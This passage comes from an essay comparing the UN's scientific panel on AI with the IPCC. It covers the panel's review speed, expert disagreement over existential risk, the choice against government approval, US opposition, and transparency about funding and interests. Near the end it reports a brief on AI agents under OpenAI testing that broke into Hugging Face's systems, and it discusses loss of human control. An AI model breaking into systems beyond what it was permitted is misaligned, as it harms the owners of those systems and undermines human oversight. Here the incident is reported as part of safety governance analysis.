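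A six-year cycle would still be too slow. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, so a chapter on capabilities from the start of that period would now be badly misleading. Other subjects change more slowly. The UN panel points out that electricity reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose, because owners had to redesign the factories first. If AI follows a similar path, chapters on its economic effects could stay useful for longer.

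The usual reply is to publish every year, with short updates in between. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to do this. According to the official page for its *Preliminary Report*, the panel will publish thematic briefs on fast-moving issues and another annual report in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

A yearly schedule weakens review because it leaves little room for the IPCC's two rounds of comments. The UN panel first met in March 2026, according to flyingpenguin, and published on 1 July. Some of the haste shows in differences between the panel's summary and its main text. The summary reports a more than tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery from automated chemistry laboratories. The main text gives the tenfold figure for data throughput, which can rise without discovery speeding up as much. The summary also states that over 60% of jobs in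 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the economics chapter gives roughly 60% of employment in the United States, compared with 1940.

A second round of review would probably have caught both slips. They are small, and a false prediction about Himalayan glaciers got through the IPCC's much longer process. But they still matter, because many officials will read only the summary. The panel has committed to revising its findings through the year. This could make up for some of the lost review if the panel also publishes outside criticism and its responses, as Tucker and colleagues suggest. Annual reports are a good answer to the objection about speed, as long as readers treat each one as closer to a well-informed draft than to an IPCC assessment.

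### Disagreement among experts

The IPCC's likely range for human-caused warming is half a degree wide, while estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe run from roughly 0% to 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) attributes the high figure to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the low one to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. In a 2023 survey cited in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI researchers gave a mean estimate of 14.4% for human extinction within 100 years. Some of the spread arises because experts are answering different questions. Many give no time frame, and some count a permanent loss of human control as "doom" while others mean extinction. Clearer questions would narrow the gap but surely not close it.

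AI researchers have no widely accepted method of long-term forecasting, and some of the most influential attempts are simply surveys of experts. Climate projections are also uncertain. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) repeats a warning that a climate model can fit past observations and still be inadequate for long-term projection. But climate researchers at least have large datasets and physical models to argue over.

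Some critics fear that a panel would lend authority to the most alarmed experts. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, makes the academic version of this argument. According to Intelligibberish's *A Georgia Tech Researcher Says AI Apocalypse Fears Are Misplaced* (2026), Mueller examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented debate full of "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". If he is right, the panel could review this literature flawlessly and still have few well-supported findings to report. Tucker and colleagues add that the UN panel's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some of its most prominent members.

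Bommasani cites the criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus favours expected, quantified outcomes and plays down extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a panel that published only what everyone accepted might leave out the dangers that governments most need to hear about.

A survey of experts cannot easily settle who is right. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that the experts who know least about AI safety research are also the least worried. Reading the research might make them worry more, or people who already worry might be more likely to take up the subject.

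Defenders reply that a panel does not need agreement because it can map the disagreement. The UN panel did this well for economic forecasts. It contrasts cautious estimates that AI will add under 1% to productivity over ten years with a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. It then cites a study of forecasts by economists, AI researchers and others, who disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI and much less about whether AI would advance. This shows officials which research would help to settle the argument.

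The panel did not do the same for loss of control, the risk that people will no longer be able to direct or shut down AI systems. It wrote that this risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and did not set out the range of expert opinion. Its examples of gaps in the evidence include jobs, biological weapons and the environment, but not loss of control. The reply to the critics is sound in principle, but the panel's first report did not follow it on loss of control, the subject where the critics are most suspicious.

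Bommasani proposes giving the job of building consensus to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew over 16,000 people in person in 2024. He suggests three pilot schemes: a working group that meets all year, a special track for papers that try to reconcile conflicting evidence, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after. He would start with narrow technical questions, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy and whether the computing power used to train a model is a good guide to its danger. President Biden's executive order on AI relied on that measure, and researchers are divided about it.

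Bommasani answers the charge that AI researchers disagree too much by saying that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, and reached consensus only through sustained effort. He adds that people can agree on a method while disputing the result. For example, experts disagree about how dangerous it is to release AI models for anyone to download, but many accept that the right measure is "marginal" risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what already exists.

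This is persuasive for the questions he picks. But NeurIPS would bring conflicts of interest, since it depends heavily on AI companies for money and many of its participants work for them. Bommasani acknowledges this and thinks rules like those for reviewing papers could manage it. That may be optimistic, because a consensus on which safety tests to trust could hurt a company far more than a rejected paper would.

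His method is also less useful for catastrophic risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that the IPCC can compare many independently built models and ask why their results differ. Until researchers have comparable models of AI risk, a panel can report that one expert puts the probability of catastrophe near zero and another near 100%, and explain their reasons, but it will have little basis for telling governments which is closer to the truth.

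## Should governments approve the findings, and what did the United Nations choose?

When the evidence cannot settle a dispute between experts, it matters a great deal who has the final say on how a report describes the dispute. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke argues that too much government involvement can make a panel lose its scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

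At the IPCC, scientists write the summary and governments approve every line. Pouget and colleagues think political interests are especially likely to dilute findings when uncertainty is high, for example when authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios. Officials want this kind of estimate for advanced AI, so the IPCC's procedure would probably do more damage to an AI report than to one on the physics of the climate.

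### Two proposed compromises

Pouget and colleagues, a group that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University brought together in 2024, proposed dividing the work between two reports. Governments would help write the UN's report over several years. They would benefit from the process as well as the text, because the officials who debated the findings would later negotiate elsewhere and make policy at home. This report would be slow and less independent, so a second body, led by scientists, would publish a yearly report on advanced AI.

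The plan leaves open who would host the second report. Pouget and colleagues consider the network of government AI safety institutes, whose future was uncertain; the OECD, which has a good record but limited membership; and the International Science Council, which is less geopolitically contentious but has weaker funding. They suggest that the two bodies share advisers and attend each other's meetings, but keep enough distance that the UN process does not slow the independent report. Even with shared advisers, a government that disliked one report could still quote the other against it.

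They also warned the UN against a purely technical panel led by scientists. Such a panel might dilute the discussion of AI's risks and lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), another Oxford plan, kept a single report and changed the voting rule. Each year, 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to government or industry would write the report, and a council of 40 governments elected by the General Assembly would review it. Any government on the council could add a dissenting footnote, much as a country can attach a reservation to a treaty, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 governments. Separate councils for industry and civil society could also add footnotes if their members agreed unanimously.

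This rule would stop a single government from forcing a change. Saudi Arabia would have needed 26 other governments to join it to keep fossil fuels out of the IPCC's 2023 summary. The rule would be less effective against a large bloc. The developing countries that Oweke represented make up 69% of the UN's 193 members, and they would hold about 28 of the council's 40 seats if it mirrored the membership. Countries this varied would seldom agree on how to rewrite a technical finding, but they might agree on a passage about who gains from AI. The final report would also need two-thirds approval, so 14 governments voting together could block it.

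The experts at the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* saw the appeal of a body like the IPCC, but noted that the IPCC's search for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk. They expected an AI body to face similar pressure from AI developers. These pressures could easily combine, since a government that hosts a leading AI company may defend the company's interests as its own. The experts thought a small specialist body might work better but could struggle to win trust or get the information it needed.

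### What the UN set up

The UN gave governments no vote on the text of the panel's reports. The General Assembly created the panel through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The panel must publish one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it may add thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. It cannot assess military uses of AI.

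Unlike the IPCC, the panel has no plenary, or assembly of governments, to approve its reports or set its rules. Its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to its *FAQ*. A March 2025 draft of the resolution proposed an advisory committee of 40 people elected by the General Assembly and an expert committee of 20 appointed by the Secretary-General, but the final version has only the panel.

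In Oweke's account of how this came about, developing countries wanted a "tenuous link" that would let governments guide the panel's administration and governance, along with more say over nominations. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke was on one side of these talks, but the public statements fit his account. The United Nations' summary of the August meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025), reports that the European Union stressed it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, the Group of 77 and China, said that nobody should mistake the bloc's "considerable flexibility" for a compromise on core priorities.

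Governments did keep some influence. The panel's co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear members' views. The Assembly appoints the experts, individual governments supply much of the money, and the Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms at its 82nd session, which begins in 2027. If the panel annoyed enough governments, it could lose its funding or its mandate, but no government can strike a sentence from its reports. This seems a reasonable trade, because threatening to end the panel is much harder than objecting to a report's wording, and other countries would notice the threat.

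A more practical gap is that the resolution has no rules for how the panel should write its reports or settle disagreements. Oweke attributes this to political expediency, because governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text instead. Governments wrote the IPCC's rules, but the UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have had to create their own while also producing the first report.

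### The American objection

The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025 without asking for a recorded vote. It could have asked for one, as it did at the same meeting on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. It did ask for a recorded vote in February 2026, when the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts for the panel came before the Assembly. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members did not vote.

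The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* (2026) reports that the United States also would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it considered the choice of experts "nontransparent".

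The panel does not literally regulate AI, as the charge against it claims, because it cannot make rules or even recommend them. But it contributes to a political process by presenting each annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting that the same resolution created. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI internationally. A government that wants no UN role in AI policy has grounds to object to that, though the Dialogue cannot regulate anyone either.

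The complaint about selection has some substance. The UN held an open call and received more than 2,600 applications, which three UN bodies reviewed. The panel's FAQ lists the criteria, such as expertise and balance between regions, but does not explain how the reviewers narrowed the applicants to 40. The panel does not look tilted against the United States, which has two members, the same number as China.

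Most replies avoided the question of the UN's mandate. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and called for developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI's future. The panel's first report later gave that argument some support. It cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. Most other countries therefore have little influence over AI unless they act together. Cyprus spoke for the European Union and 15 other countries, including Canada, Israel and South Korea, and called the panel's independence essential to its legitimacy.

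The United Kingdom gave the most useful answer, urging the experts to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and then to publish those procedures. A panel that governments do not control needs another way to earn their trust, and publishing its procedures is an obvious one.

### What the panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced its preliminary report in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The text reflects the panel's independence. The panel wrote that concentrating AI in a small number of firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture". IPCC delegations have fought hardest over sentences that single out a group of countries, and it is hard to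 imagine the United States and China both approving this one.

A panel that is independent of governments may still favour the UN, however. The panel wrote that AI developers, governments and scientists need a lasting forum for discussion, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option". It also listed many existing venues and said that a UN platform would complement them. This still comes close to recommending a UN platform, and the panel's support staff come largely from UN agencies. The US government could fairly cite the passage as an example of what it objected to.

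On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reviews how fields such as aviation and nuclear power manage comparable dangers. It makes no recommendations and does not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control is. It is more careful than the panel's treatment of the subject in July because it distinguishes what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable systems.

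The panel released the brief about two months after the incident ended, whereas governments at the IPCC have spent more than two years failing to agree when their next reports should appear. One drawback of this speed was that the brief came out as an "advance unedited version", with a promise of updates. Oweke also points out that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. With no governments to insist on caution, the panel has to restrain its own publicity. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), is more dramatic than the panel's summary of the brief and includes the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

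### Money, interests and disagreement

Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel has asserted its independence without demonstrating it. Their criticism concerns the panel's donors, its secretariat, its members' interests and how it handles disagreement.

Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, but the panel has not published what they disclosed. The European Medicines Agency publishes declarations in a searchable database, and experts on the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act must make theirs public, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The IPCC, like the UN panel, keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to have such a committee too, and rules on when members must step aside.

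Such rules matter because some members work for the companies whose products they assess. Oweke counts four members, out of 40, whose main job is at a large American technology company. The resolution allows this, whereas Morse and colleagues would have barred current industry employees from their expert committee. The four cannot outvote the other 36, and they may know things about how companies build AI that academics do not. The risk is greater in small drafting groups, where one well-informed member can shape a passage that few others can check. Publishing who drafted each section would help readers judge that risk.

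Government ties raise the same concern, because experts who serve "in a personal capacity" still have employers to return to. Ukraine abstained in February because of the Russian member, who Ukraine said had close links with Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank.

The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. It does not publish the amounts, any conditions, or which contributions were in kind. The resolution asked for voluntary contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency", and a list of four names seems to do little to meet that request. Tucker and colleagues state that none of this is evidence of capture. They recommend pooling the money so that no donor can be linked to a particular report.

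They also want a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, which the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates. That office has its own policy mandate and handles the panel's fundraising and communications. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give the office the job and wanted to draw on expertise from across the UN. A partial safeguard already exists, though Tucker and colleagues do not mention it. The staff who help with drafting and editing belong to the United Nations University, a research body, and answer to the panel on content.

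The strongest criticism is that the panel describes its job as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement, but its preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" and records no individual dissent. Tucker and colleagues slightly overstate this when they quote the panel as noting that "no member endorses every point". The panel wrote that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". That disclaimer is standard, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether one member doubted a finding or 15 did. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, has published its procedures and lets advisers record a dissent. He could propose the same for the UN panel without asking any government.

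The panel does not appear to have published its operating procedures since then, or to have replied to Tucker and colleagues. In late September its website had no page devoted to procedures. The panel is still new, and it describes the July report as the basis for wider consultation with outside experts. But the United Kingdom asked for published procedures in February, and the panel will need them before it finishes its next annual report, due by May 2027.

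### Does the comparison with climate do harm?

An "IPCC for AI" might inherit the IPCC's political disputes before it had published anything. Oweke reports that approving IPCC summaries has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and Pouget and colleagues also mention the IPCC's growing politicisation. GPAI, for example, dropped its original name when the first Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel.

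The events of 2026 suggest that the name now matters less, because AI has political conflicts of its own that a panel would face whatever it was called. The UN did not call its panel an IPCC, and the United States opposed it anyway. The American statements were about sovereignty, technological competition and authoritarian influence, and climate does not appear in published accounts of them. Countries also divided differently than they do over climate. In 2018 Russia joined the United States in refusing to welcome the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, but in 2026 it voted for the AI panel alongside America's European allies and China.

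Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, but with the UN's AI panel they have only appointed the people who wrote the findings. An official who hears that the UN has created an IPCC for AI may wrongly assume that governments have approved its findings too.
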